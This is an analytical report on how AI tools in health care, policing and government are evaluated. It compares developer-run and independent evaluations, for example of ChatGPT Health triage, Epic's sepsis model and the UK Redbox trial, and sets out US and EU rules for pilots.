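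The value of better notes is less clear. The tool prompts officers to write more, and in the trial they could copy parts of its suggestions into the record, so a physician who reads the record later may be rating better care or only better paperwork. The trial also checked some specific decisions. Among patients with a fever, officers handled antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial also found no clear improvement in diagnosing or treating high blood pressure. These groups were small, but the results give some reason not to treat a better note as proof of a better decision. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

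Patients' reports can also mislead. In the first study, patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere when a physician judged that they had received inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than when all their medicine was appropriate (12.3%). Some of those given inappropriate medicine probably wanted an antibiotic and got one, which may explain the lower rate.

Two other things may have made the tool look less useful in the trial. The trial added no incentives to follow the tool's advice, and officers fully followed only 195 of the 1,000 red alerts that the panel reviewed, although the panel rated 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Some officers in the trial's control group had also probably used the tool that spring. In the first study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests they had learned to avoid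 some mistakes. If officers in the control group kept what they had learned, that group was better than one that had never used the tool.

### The outside test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for consumers with medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers mostly from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing whether it told people to seek care urgently enough (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without test results. Three physicians first decided how urgent each case was, on a four-level scale from staying at home to going to the emergency department. The researchers then ran all 60 versions under 16 conditions, changing the patient's race and sex, adding obstacles such as a lack of transport, or having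 a friend say the symptoms were nothing serious, which gave 960 responses.

In 52% of responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also advised seeing a doctor for 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home. Its suicide warnings were inconsistent. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when a patient mentioned thoughts of taking pills, but in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same case.

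The 52% is 33 misses in 64 responses. Those responses came from four of the 60 scenarios and covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health recognised the emergency in all 128 responses. The 52% is therefore worrying for asthma, but it isn't a rate for emergencies in general.

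OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people use the product, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). A spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which it can ask follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access while the company worked on its safety. The first point is a fair criticism, because the researchers' prompt told the system to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first. However, a patient having an asthma attack may not stay to answer follow-up questions. As for the second point, a limited release is a good time to find such faults.

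A later retest supports part of OpenAI's objection, although it used other models. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same 60 scenarios on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the original variations in race, sex and circumstances. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency scenarios in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the scenarios as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. With the rewritten scenarios and single-letter answers, it was 21%.

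The higher rate partly reflects how the researchers scored free answers. All the answers counted as under-triage advised seeing a doctor soon, typically the same day, and many told the patient to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms returned. The scorers had to put such advice into one of four categories, and chose "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who checked a sample of the answers did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once, which the benchmark treated as the correct answer.

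Fraile Navarro and colleagues also withdrew a general claim from an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation "rescues" the models' triage. They had based it on scenarios generated with language models. On the original scenarios, free answers did slightly worse overall than the exam-style prompt. They never tested ChatGPT Health, so their results can't show whether it has improved. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that the newer ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, but it can't show improvement either, because the cases were different.

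Outside testers can also exaggerate. Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* suggested that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health, but Medical Economics gives that figure for health questions to ChatGPT as a whole.

### Measurements from education and medicine

Single cases can't show how large the gap usually is, partly because tests that contradict a company's figures get more attention than tests that confirm them. Education and medicine have enough studies to calculate an average gap.

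*Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared studies that a programme's developer had carried out or paid for with studies by independent researchers. The studies came from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database of education studies that meet set design standards. The average effect was about 0.31 standard deviations in the developers' studies and about 0.17 in the independent ones. An effect of 0.31 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, and one of 0.17 to about the 57th.

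Wolf and colleagues found evidence that developers do not get better results only because they test better programmes. Crude design faults are also an unlikely explanation, since all the studies had to meet the database's standards. Developers may be quicker to abandon or shelve a study that is going badly, or may choose measures closer to what their programme teaches.

A Cochrane review of medical evidence, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), found a similar pattern for drugs and medical devices. It combined 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), so if half of the independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely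 to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

The sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual checks of trial quality, and they did better on blinding. A reader who examined one trial at a time might therefore find nothing wrong. Bias can enter before the trial, when the company chooses a weak rival drug or too low a dose of it, or afterward, when the company decides what to publish. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs that already look promising, which would raise their success rate without any bias.

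Neither review is about AI, and a software company can change its product far more easily than a drug company can. But an AI developer that chooses its own metric, comparator and test cases can get a flattering result in much the same ways as a drug company.

### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known outside test of medical AI is now mainly of historical interest. Epic, whose record software many American hospitals use, sold a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's accuracy figures for the model, measured as area under the curve, were between 0.76 and 0.83. This measure is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so a coin toss would score 0.5.

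In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model and its alert threshold before using it.

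Much of the gap depended on the cutoff time for scores. The Michigan researchers counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they included scores from up to three hours afterwards, the figure rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then, doctors have often ordered tests or antibiotics because they suspect sepsis, and the model's scores can reflect those orders. This makes the model look accurate even though it gives doctors little new information.

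Epic overhauled the model in 2022, changing the data it uses and its definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The 2021 result is therefore weak evidence of the current version's accuracy, but its lesson about timing still holds. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) again used Michigan patients and found that the Epic model did little better than chance when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

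### Police reports written with AI

Axon, an American company that makes body cameras and Tasers, launched Draft One in 2024. The tool uses a language model to draft a report from the audio of an officer's body camera, and the officer then corrects and signs it. Axon said that police in Fort Collins, Colorado, an early customer, had cut the time they spent writing reports by 82%.

In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the promise that AI assistance would make police reports faster to write, using a randomised trial at a medium-sized American department. They published their analysis plan in advance and compared 755 reports by 85 officers, written with or without AI assistance. The tool made no significant difference to how long a report took. A separate analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year had the same result.

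An officer who sees a full draft appear within seconds may well feel that it has saved most of the work, but reading it, filling in what the camera did not record and checking it against memory also take time. A customer's early estimate can easily miss that extra time, particularly if the first users are enthusiasts. The researchers left open whether the tool affects other things, such as the quality of reports, so the trial does not show that it is useless. The trial also covered only one department and an early version of the tool.

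### Separating the causes of a gap

A developer's result can differ from an independent one because of bias, new data, a harder outcome or a changed version, and often because of several of these at once. A tester has to vary one factor at a time to separate their effects.

Suppose the company that developed the benefits tool reports that 95% of the tool's drafts are correct, and a university later finds 85%. The university could first run the version the company tested on the same claims and score the drafts itself. If it gets 92%, 3 points of the gap come from how the company scored the drafts. It could then run that version on claims from other offices. If accuracy falls to 84%, another 8 points come from the new data. It could then run the current version on those new claims. If that scores 85%, the update has gained 1 point. Without these steps, the department might accuse the company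 of dishonesty when the larger problem is that claimants in other offices fill in the form in ways the tool handles less accurately.

Bias is the hardest cause to isolate because it can affect which test a company runs as well as how it scores the answers. The university could reproduce the 95% exactly even if the company had run six other tests and not reported them. The education and drug reviews are better evidence of this kind of bias because it appears as a pattern across many studies, but they can't show how much of the difference in any one study is due to it.

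Unfamiliar patients can't have been the main reason Epic's model scored lower at Michigan, because the later cut-off, applied to the same patients, closed most of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. New data can still lower a score without any dishonesty, since hospitals differ in whom they treat and how they record care.

When one evaluation measures a harder outcome than the other, their results are on different scales, so the gap between them can't be found by subtraction. A 2% treatment failure rate, for example, can't be subtracted from a 13% reduction in treatment errors. For the benefits tool, the share of correct drafts might rise while the share of refusals that tribunals overturn stays the same, perhaps because caseworkers were already catching the mistakes that matter. Both results would be accurate, but the department would need the tribunal result to decide whether the tool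 is worth buying.

A change of version can make results better or worse. The first Penda study used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the trial used a release from May 2025. Penda also adjusted the tool's instructions during the first month of its own study. Agweyu and colleagues call the two tools almost identical, so the version probably explains little of the difference between those results. The version matters more for ChatGPT Health, which the Mount Sinai researchers tested over three days in January 2026. A developer that responds to a bad result by saying it has since updated the product may well be right, but the update also makes the developer's own earlier results out of date.

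## When is an internal evaluation enough?

Developers' results are often too favourable, but it doesn't follow that every pilot needs an outside tester. An independent trial of a tool that books meeting rooms would probably cost more than all the tool's mistakes. Five questions settle most cases:

1. Do the outputs affect anyone outside the test team?
2. How bad is the worst credible error, and can anyone reverse it?
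3. How many people does the pilot expose?
4. Would anyone notice an error?
5. Will the result serve to improve the system, to expand its use or to support a public claim?

### Why these questions matter

Staff who join a pilot usually know that the tool may be wrong and can ignore it, but a claimant or patient often can't. If the outputs stay within the team, the people who suffer from a weak evaluation can also complain about it. However, it is easy to misjudge whether a pilot affects people outside the team. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a prototype that wrote care notes in Austrian nursing homes from recordings of conversations between care workers and residents. The care workers were the users, but the notes were about the residents, and some of the content was inaccurate.

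The worst credible error is the most serious mistake that people who know the work think could really happen. An accuracy figure does not show it, because a misspelt name and a wrongly stopped payment each count as one mistake. Whether an error can be reversed matters as much as its size. If a late benefit leads to an eviction, for example, paying the benefit in full afterwards does not undo the eviction.

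A larger pilot is more informative because it is more likely to reveal rare faults that small tests miss. It is also more dangerous because those faults can cause harm, and the total harm grows with the number of people exposed.

How long a fault continues depends on whether anyone notices it. If the people affected report each error with probability *d*, the first report comes, on average, with error number 1/*d*. If staff catch and report half the mistakes in their own meeting notes, the first report will come at about the second mistake. If only one claimant in 50 realises that software caused a problem and complains, the tool will have harmed about 50 people by the first complaint. Reporting can also decline as a tool becomes familiar. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes a hospital assistant that received less feedback after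 its month-long pilot, although only 28 physicians took part in the pilot and 1,028 people used the tool later.

A team's reason for evaluating a tool affects how hard it will look for faults. Finding faults helps engineers who want to repair the tool, but it can hurt their case if they want approval for a wider launch. The officials who decide on the launch rely on what the engineers report. A public claim reaches even more people, most of whom can't check it. One evaluation often serves several of these purposes. i.AI, a team inside the UK government that builds AI tools, tests only its own tools, and *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) lists both improving the product and building the case for future investment among the reasons for testing them.

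The answers shouldn't be added up into a score, because a credible risk of serious, lasting harm to someone outside the team is reason enough for external validation, even if the pilot involves only 20 people. A public claim also needs an outside check, but only of the claim itself. For moderate harms, the decision should depend on how many people are affected and how likely someone is to notice an error. An outside tester is probably unnecessary for a tool that sometimes sends a confusing letter to 30 claimants, who will ring up to complain, but probably necessary if the same tool sends letters to 30,000 people.

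### Meeting notes and fraud flags

Suppose a benefits department plans two pilots. In one, 40 staff try a tool that summarises their internal meetings. In the other, three offices try a tool that flags claims for possible fraud, and they withhold payment on each flagged claim until an investigator reviews it.

| | Meeting summaries | Fraud flags |
|---|---|---|
| **People outside the team** | None, if the notes stay with those who attended | Every claimant in the three offices |
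| **Worst credible error** | A note gives the wrong deadline, and a colleague corrects it | An honest claimant loses a month's payment and falls behind on rent |
| **People exposed** | 40 staff | 2,000 claimants |
| **Chance of noticing** | Good, because the readers were at the meeting | Poor, because claimants don't know about the flag and nobody investigates unflagged claims |
| **Use of the result** | To decide what to fix | To decide whether every office should use the tool |

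An internal evaluation is enough for the meeting tool but not for the fraud tool, where even a truthful internal figure could badly mislead the department. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 claims (2%) are fraudulent. The tool catches 32 of them and wrongly flags 98 (5%) of the 1,960 legitimate claims. It has then classified 1,894 claims correctly, so the supplier can truthfully report an accuracy of about 95%. But a tool that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate, and 98 of the 130 people whose payments the offices hold back, about three in four, have done nothing wrong.

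These verdicts depend on how the department uses the tools. If managers start using the summaries as evidence in disciplinary hearings, someone could lose their job because of a wrong sentence, and they may not have been at the meeting to correct it. If a minister announces that the tool saves every official half an hour a day, someone outside the department should check that figure. The fraud tool could run for two months with only an internal evaluation if its flags stayed hidden, because no claimant would lose money. The department would need external validation before the flags began to delay payments.

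The team that wants to run a pilot shouldn't be the only one to answer the five questions, because it is likely to underestimate how serious the pilot's worst credible error would be. Someone from another part of the department, or a welfare adviser who sees what happens when payments stop, could review the answers in an afternoon.

### How engineers and bank regulators set the level of independence

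Safety engineers already match an assessor's independence to what is at stake. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as one that shuts a valve when pressure in a tank gets too high. It gives each safety function an integrity level from 1 to 4, based on how much the function must reduce risk. A function that is needed only occasionally must fail less than one time in ten at level 1 and less than one time in 10,000 at level 4. The level then determines who may assess the system. *Functional Safety Assessments*, a guide from the industrial control equipment maker Yokogawa, reproduces the table of these requirements from the standard's 2010 edition.

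| Integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| **1** | Independent person |
| **2** | Independent person or independent department, depending on the circumstances |
| **3** | Independent department or independent organisation, depending on the circumstances |
| **4** | Independent organisation |

At levels 2 and 3, the stricter option is more appropriate when the design or technology is new, the system is complex, or the developers have little experience with anything similar. Most AI pilots would meet at least one of those conditions.

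An independent organisation need not be another company. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* cites a note in the standard that lets a firm use its own assessors at this level if they are separate from the developers in management and resources. This is close to the managerial and financial independence that NASA requires. The process industries have a looser standard, IEC 61511. According to ABB, another equipment maker, it doesn't tie independence to the integrity level or the consequences of failure. So even safety engineers don't all accept the graded scheme. The integrity levels also deal with physical accidents, and there is no agreed way to place a stopped benefit payment on the scale. The practice of fixing the severity before choosing the assessor still carries over to AI pilots.

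American bank regulators rely more on judgement. Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default, and regulators expect someone to subject those models to "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance defined this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Effective challenge depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence, so reviewers did not provide it if managers could ignore them, even if they understood the model.

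In April 2026 the regulators replaced that guidance. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. The rigour of their work should match the model's materiality, which depends on how much the bank's decisions rely on the model and what the model is for. A bank may do little more than list and monitor an immaterial model. The guidance also states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the organisation chart. This is true, but outsiders can check an organisation chart much more easily than they can judge the rigour of a review.

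The guidance has limited force for AI pilots. It isn't binding, applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. KPMG (2026) reported that the regulators planned to ask for information on both types of AI.

The guidance's idea of materiality would also need changing before a benefits office could use it. The guidance defines model risk by the adverse financial consequences of using a model, mostly for the bank. By that measure, a fraud tool for a small benefit would be immaterial because its errors would hardly affect the department's budget, even though claimants would bear nearly all the harm.

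### What makes an internal evaluation credible

Even when internal evaluation is enough, the department needs to be able to trust it. The most important safeguard is to have a separate team do the evaluation and report directly to whoever decides on the launch. If the evaluators report to the product manager instead, bad findings go first to someone with a reason to play them down.

The team should write its plan before it sees any results, and give a dated copy to someone outside the project. The plan should name the primary outcome, the cases to include and the result that would stop the expansion. For example, it could state that the team will not extend the tool if more than 5% of summaries contain an invented fact. If the figure turns out to be 7%, the written limit makes it harder to justify extending the tool on the grounds that most of the inventions were minor.

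Locking the version is harder for software that its makers improve every week. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* suggests testing a frozen snapshot and merging it with the live version later, or waiting until the product is more stable.

i.AI points out that if a pilot counts human work as 100% correct, no tool can beat it. It suggests borrowing the non-inferiority trial from medicine, which tests whether a faster or cheaper method is worse than the old one by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose caseworkers get 90% of claims right and the department will accept a loss of up to 2 percentage points. If the tool is just as accurate as the caseworkers, the department would need about 3,500 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the loss is within the margin. Few pilots are that large, so many statements that a tool is "as good as" staff go beyond the pilot's evidence.

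The comparison group also has to go without the tool. i.AI found that people in its control groups borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the product, and it now suggests assigning whole teams instead of individuals, or giving everyone access in turn. Without a comparison group, evaluators have to rely on what users say about how they worked before. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* at least surveyed 2,535 people without Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, alongside 1,716 users. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reported a saving of 19 minutes a day from the trial, but the surveys still relied on people's own accounts of their work.

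Publishing bad results is the most convincing sign of good faith, because it goes against the organization's own interests. The UK Department for Business and Trade ran its own Copilot trial with 1,000 staff. Its evaluators reported that most users saved time but some tasks took longer, and they found no evidence of higher productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). The department also published that users had seen Copilot make things up and had checked its work inconsistently. However, the department had bought Copilot rather than built it, and publishing poor results about its own software would have been a harder test of good faith.

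### The Redbox trial

The same department did have its own software, Redbox, which lets officials upload documents, ask questions about them and get summaries. i.AI wrote the original code, and the department's AI team adapted it. An initial three-month trial had 15 participants. Laing (2024), in *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT*, described the outcomes as promising, based mainly on users' comments, and announced plans to give more staff access. Laing cautioned that it was early days, but the title already claimed publicly that generative AI was accelerating outcomes.

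The main trial ran from December 2024 to March 2025. By February, about 200 people were taking part and around 50 used the tool each day. The Department for Business and Trade's *DBT*, a public record of how Redbox works, describes a monitoring and evaluation team separate from the developers. The team planned to survey participants before and after they got the tool, have them keep a diary for a week, interview some of them, and weigh the costs against the benefits. Users could also report a bad answer from within the tool.

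*Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned second phase that would compare Redbox with Copilot through people who had access to both. For Copilot, the evaluators also planned to verify the time savings by watching colleagues do the same task with and without the tool. Their plan for Redbox included neither this exercise nor a group of staff without an AI tool, so it depended heavily on participants' own estimates, which tend to be generous. According to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, the official report on a cross-government trial of AI coding assistants acknowledged that optimism might have led users to overestimate their savings.

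The version also wasn't locked during the trial. The developers worked on Redbox daily, so a diary from January and an interview from March may be about noticeably different versions.

The Department for Business and Trade published its evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), on 28 September 2026, almost 18 months after the trial ended. It covers the tool's benefits and challenges and staff attitudes to AI. By the time it came out, the tool had changed a good deal. In February, Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) had announced in *From Redbox to DBT Assist* that it had a new name, a new interface and separate functions for checking ministerial submissions and looking up companies. They also recommended the department's approach to the rest of government as "a replicable pattern". Senior officials may well have seen the evaluators' results before they approved the extension, but nobody outside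 could compare the recommendation with the published evidence until September.

Internal evaluation was enough for the trial itself, whatever savings the participants recorded. The users were officials, the department told them to verify every answer, and it ruled out uses where an error could have severe consequences. The worst plausible error in a summary was probably a false statement in a briefing, which is embarrassing but usually correctable. A leak of trade documents would have been worse, but the department's data protection and security staff had approved the system before the trial began. The weak point was noticing errors, since colleagues in the same department had not checked output consistently during the Copilot trial.

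The internal evaluation was also enough for deciding what to improve and whether to let a few hundred more officials use the tool for the same work, but not for showing that Redbox makes civil servants more productive or that other departments should adopt it. Those claims needed a comparison group and an evaluator with no stake in the software. Analysts from another department could have observed a sample of tasks, which would also have avoided showing sensitive documents to a private firm.

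The newer functions need an evaluation of their own. The public record had listed advanced reasoning and planning among the tasks Redbox was not designed for, yet in February 2026 the team was working on a "Negotiation Planner" for trade precedents. The planner may turn out to be only a search tool, but results from officials summarising documents can't show whether it is safe to use when preparing a negotiation. The American bank guidance likewise recommends considering further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use.

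### Would outside review stop useful trials?

Requiring outside review of every pilot would stop some of them. The first Redbox trial had 15 users, and arranging a contract for an independent evaluation could have taken longer than the three-month trial itself. Small trials on real work also reveal problems that earlier stages miss. Koeszegi's project in the nursing homes ran for 15 months and involved 43 care workers and residents. Real use still revealed requirements that had not come up in the earlier design stages, many of them related to privacy and autonomy. If such prototypes needed outside approval before being used in real work, developers would discover these problems later, when more people were affected.

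Delaying a tool for review can itself harm patients if the tool helps clinicians catch a dangerous illness. The bank guidance allows for this by letting a bank use a model before validation is complete when the need is urgent, provided the bank takes the model's limitations into account and sets suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

But a claimant who loses a month's payment in a pilot is as badly off as one who loses it after the national launch. Calling the exercise a pilot may give the department a legal exemption, but it doesn't reduce the claimant's loss. In some ways the claimant in the pilot is worse off, because the system is at its least tested, the claimant usually hasn't agreed to take part, and most of the benefit of what the department learns will go to later claimants.

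The objection therefore holds for most pilots, but not for those that can seriously hurt people. Even for those, the department can often remove the danger instead of commissioning a review. In the fraud pilot, nearly all the harm comes from withholding payments during an investigation. If the offices kept paying, an honest claimant who was wrongly flagged would face an unpleasant interview, and the department would lose some money to fraud and might not recover it. An internal evaluation by a separate team could then be enough for a pilot in three offices, though not for a decision to use the tool in every office. If the department insists on stopping payments from the first day, it should commission external validation first.

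## What do current rules require of a pilot?

In most places, the department could start the fraud pilot without commissioning external validation. American and European rules are less strict for pilots than for full deployment. Canada requires expert review of riskier government systems before they go into use, and guidance for police forces in England and Wales keeps early tests away from the public.

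### The American exemption for pilots

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), issued by OMB, the White House budget office. The memo seems to be in force without amendment. In August 2026 the government's personnel agency was still advising departments on how to apply it, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), an article in FedScoop, a government technology news site.

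The strictest requirements are for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding benefit claims or detecting fraud against government services. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it, keep suitable human oversight, offer people a human review and a chance to appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. An agency that doesn't meet these requirements must stop using the system.

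Pilots are exempt from all of these practices on four conditions:

1. The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
2. The agency's chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
3. When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
4. The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

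OMB sets no numerical limit on a pilot's scale or duration. An eight-week pilot in three offices would clearly qualify, but an agency with 1,000 offices could argue that a year-long pilot in 100 of them is also limited. The third and fourth conditions apply only when the agency finds them possible or practicable, so the certificate is the main safeguard. The official who signs it is also responsible for promoting AI across the agency.

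It is also unclear whom the opt-out protects. In the fraud pilot, investigators interact with the tool, while claimants may never learn that it exists. An opt-out that covers only investigators gives claimants no say. If it also covers claimants, the department could argue that an opt-out is impossible because people committing fraud would be the first to use it.

Outsiders may have trouble telling how often agencies use the pilot exemption. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver they grant from the minimum practices, and of each decision that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. For pilots, OMB requires only the central record, though some pilots appear in agencies' annual public inventories of AI uses.

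### What the "independent reviewer" does

An agency that wants to go beyond a pilot must include an independent review in its impact assessment. The reviewer works for the agency but took no part in developing the system, and looks for concerns or gaps in the assessment. The agency attaches the reviewer's comments and shows them to the official responsible for accepting the risk, who can accept it despite a serious objection.

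This gives the reviewer some technical independence. OMB doesn't require a separate chain of command or budget, so the reviewer could report to the same manager as the project team. The review also isn't external validation, because the reviewer works for the operator.

Reviewing an assessment also takes much less work than repeating the tests, and it catches different mistakes. A careful reviewer of the fraud tool's assessment would notice that an accuracy of 95% doesn't show how many honest claimants lose a payment. But the assessment could look sound even if the supplier had trained the tool on some of the test claims or counted every doubtful flag as correct. To find either fault, someone would have to run the same version on claims the supplier had never seen and score the results again.

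The memo requires the agency to test high-impact AI before deployment, even if the agency can't see the code, model or data. The agency can query the system and observe the outputs, or give test data to the vendor and get the results back. With the second method, the vendor runs the test and sees the cases, although OMB elsewhere encourages agencies to make sure that vendors don't train on test data.

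### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices for high-impact AI in place. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reviewed their published inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, including helping to review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four other uses or moved them back to "pre-deployment", so the requirements no longer applied to them. NASA told the reporters that its only high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos, which it didn't class as high-impact. Several departments,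 including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor published an update. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include an app that identifies people from photographs during law enforcement operations.

These results show more about paperwork than about testing, because agencies fill in the inventories themselves and FedScoop could not check the quality of the underlying tests. Still, getting a colleague's comments on an impact assessment is about the easiest check an agency could make, and after a year NASA had not finished it for any system.

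Some agencies avoided the requirements by reclassifying systems. The Department of Energy decided that two Copilot tools were not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency decided the same about a records management system. Those decisions may well be right, since office software is rarely a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights.

The personnel agency, OPM, went further in August, advising that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that summaries and recommendations about a candidate will probably strongly influence who gets the job. Under M-25-21, a system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

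An agency that accepts OPM's reasoning doesn't need the pilot exemption, because under that reasoning the minimum practices don't apply at any stage. The reasoning could be correct for a particular tool, but only if officials review the tool's work independently, which an agency usually can't know before watching them use it. If caseworkers accept 99% of a tool's recommendations after spending ten seconds on each, the tool is the main basis for their decisions, even if the staff manual requires independent review.

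### Who assesses high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act calls the developer the "provider" and the operator the "deployer". It has its own category of "high-risk" systems, which are either AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices, or AI for uses listed in Annex III. The annex has eight headings, including biometrics, employment, law enforcement and access to public benefits.

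Someone has to check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. Under seven of the eight headings, the European Commission's *Article 43* assigns this check to the provider, with no outside body involved. The company selling the benefits tool would therefore assess its own product.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need to be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for the task. A provider of such a system that has fully applied the EU's harmonised technical standards can either assess itself or use a notified body. If it has applied only some of the standards, or if they don't exist yet, it generally has to use a notified body. AI in a regulated product follows the procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body too.

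A notified body can do more than an American agency's independent reviewer. It examines the provider's documents and quality management, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. But the provider can choose any notified body and normally pays it, so the notified body isn't fully independent financially. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, the regulator replaces the notified body. The provider then can't choose its assessor, but one part of the state is checking a system that another part will use.

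The Commission can also require outside assessment under the other seven headings. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

### The EU dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of these requirements in July 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendments were in force by the end of that month, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The dates that now matter most for pilots are listed below.

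| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| **2 August 2026** | Wider rules on testing in real-world conditions |
| **2 August 2027** | Each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox in operation |
| **2 December 2027** | Requirements for high-risk systems on the Annex III list |
| **2 August 2028** | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| **2 August 2030** | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

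Until December 2027, a company can put the benefits tool into service without the Act's assessment. If it does so in November 2027 and leaves the design largely unchanged, it has until August 2030 to comply, because a public authority uses the tool. A similar tool used by a private employer would have no deadline to comply unless its design changed significantly.

### Testing on real people under Article 60

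According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the EU AI Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a system's launch, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. *Article 60*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems this way. A provider that meets them can try its system on real work before the system has passed its assessment, so Article 60 is roughly the EU's version of the pilot exemption.

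The provider first writes a plan that covers the test's aims, methods and duration, and the people and places involved. It sends the plan to the national regulator, known as the market surveillance authority. If the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law doesn't allow silent approval. The provider must also register the test, and tests for policing and migration go into a non-public part of the EU database. A test can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to another six.

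Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The provider and operator must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. In law enforcement, a provider can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

The fraud pilot would have trouble meeting these conditions. Few claimants would agree to let an experimental tool stop their payments. The department also couldn't reverse an eviction caused by a stopped payment. Both conditions would be much easier to meet if the department kept paying everyone while investigators looked into the flags.

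Article 60 doesn't require an outside tester. The provider can run the test alone or with the future operator. The regulator can inspect the test and stop it, but doesn't have to repeat any of the provider's measurements. The plan also counts as approved if the regulator misses the deadline to respond.

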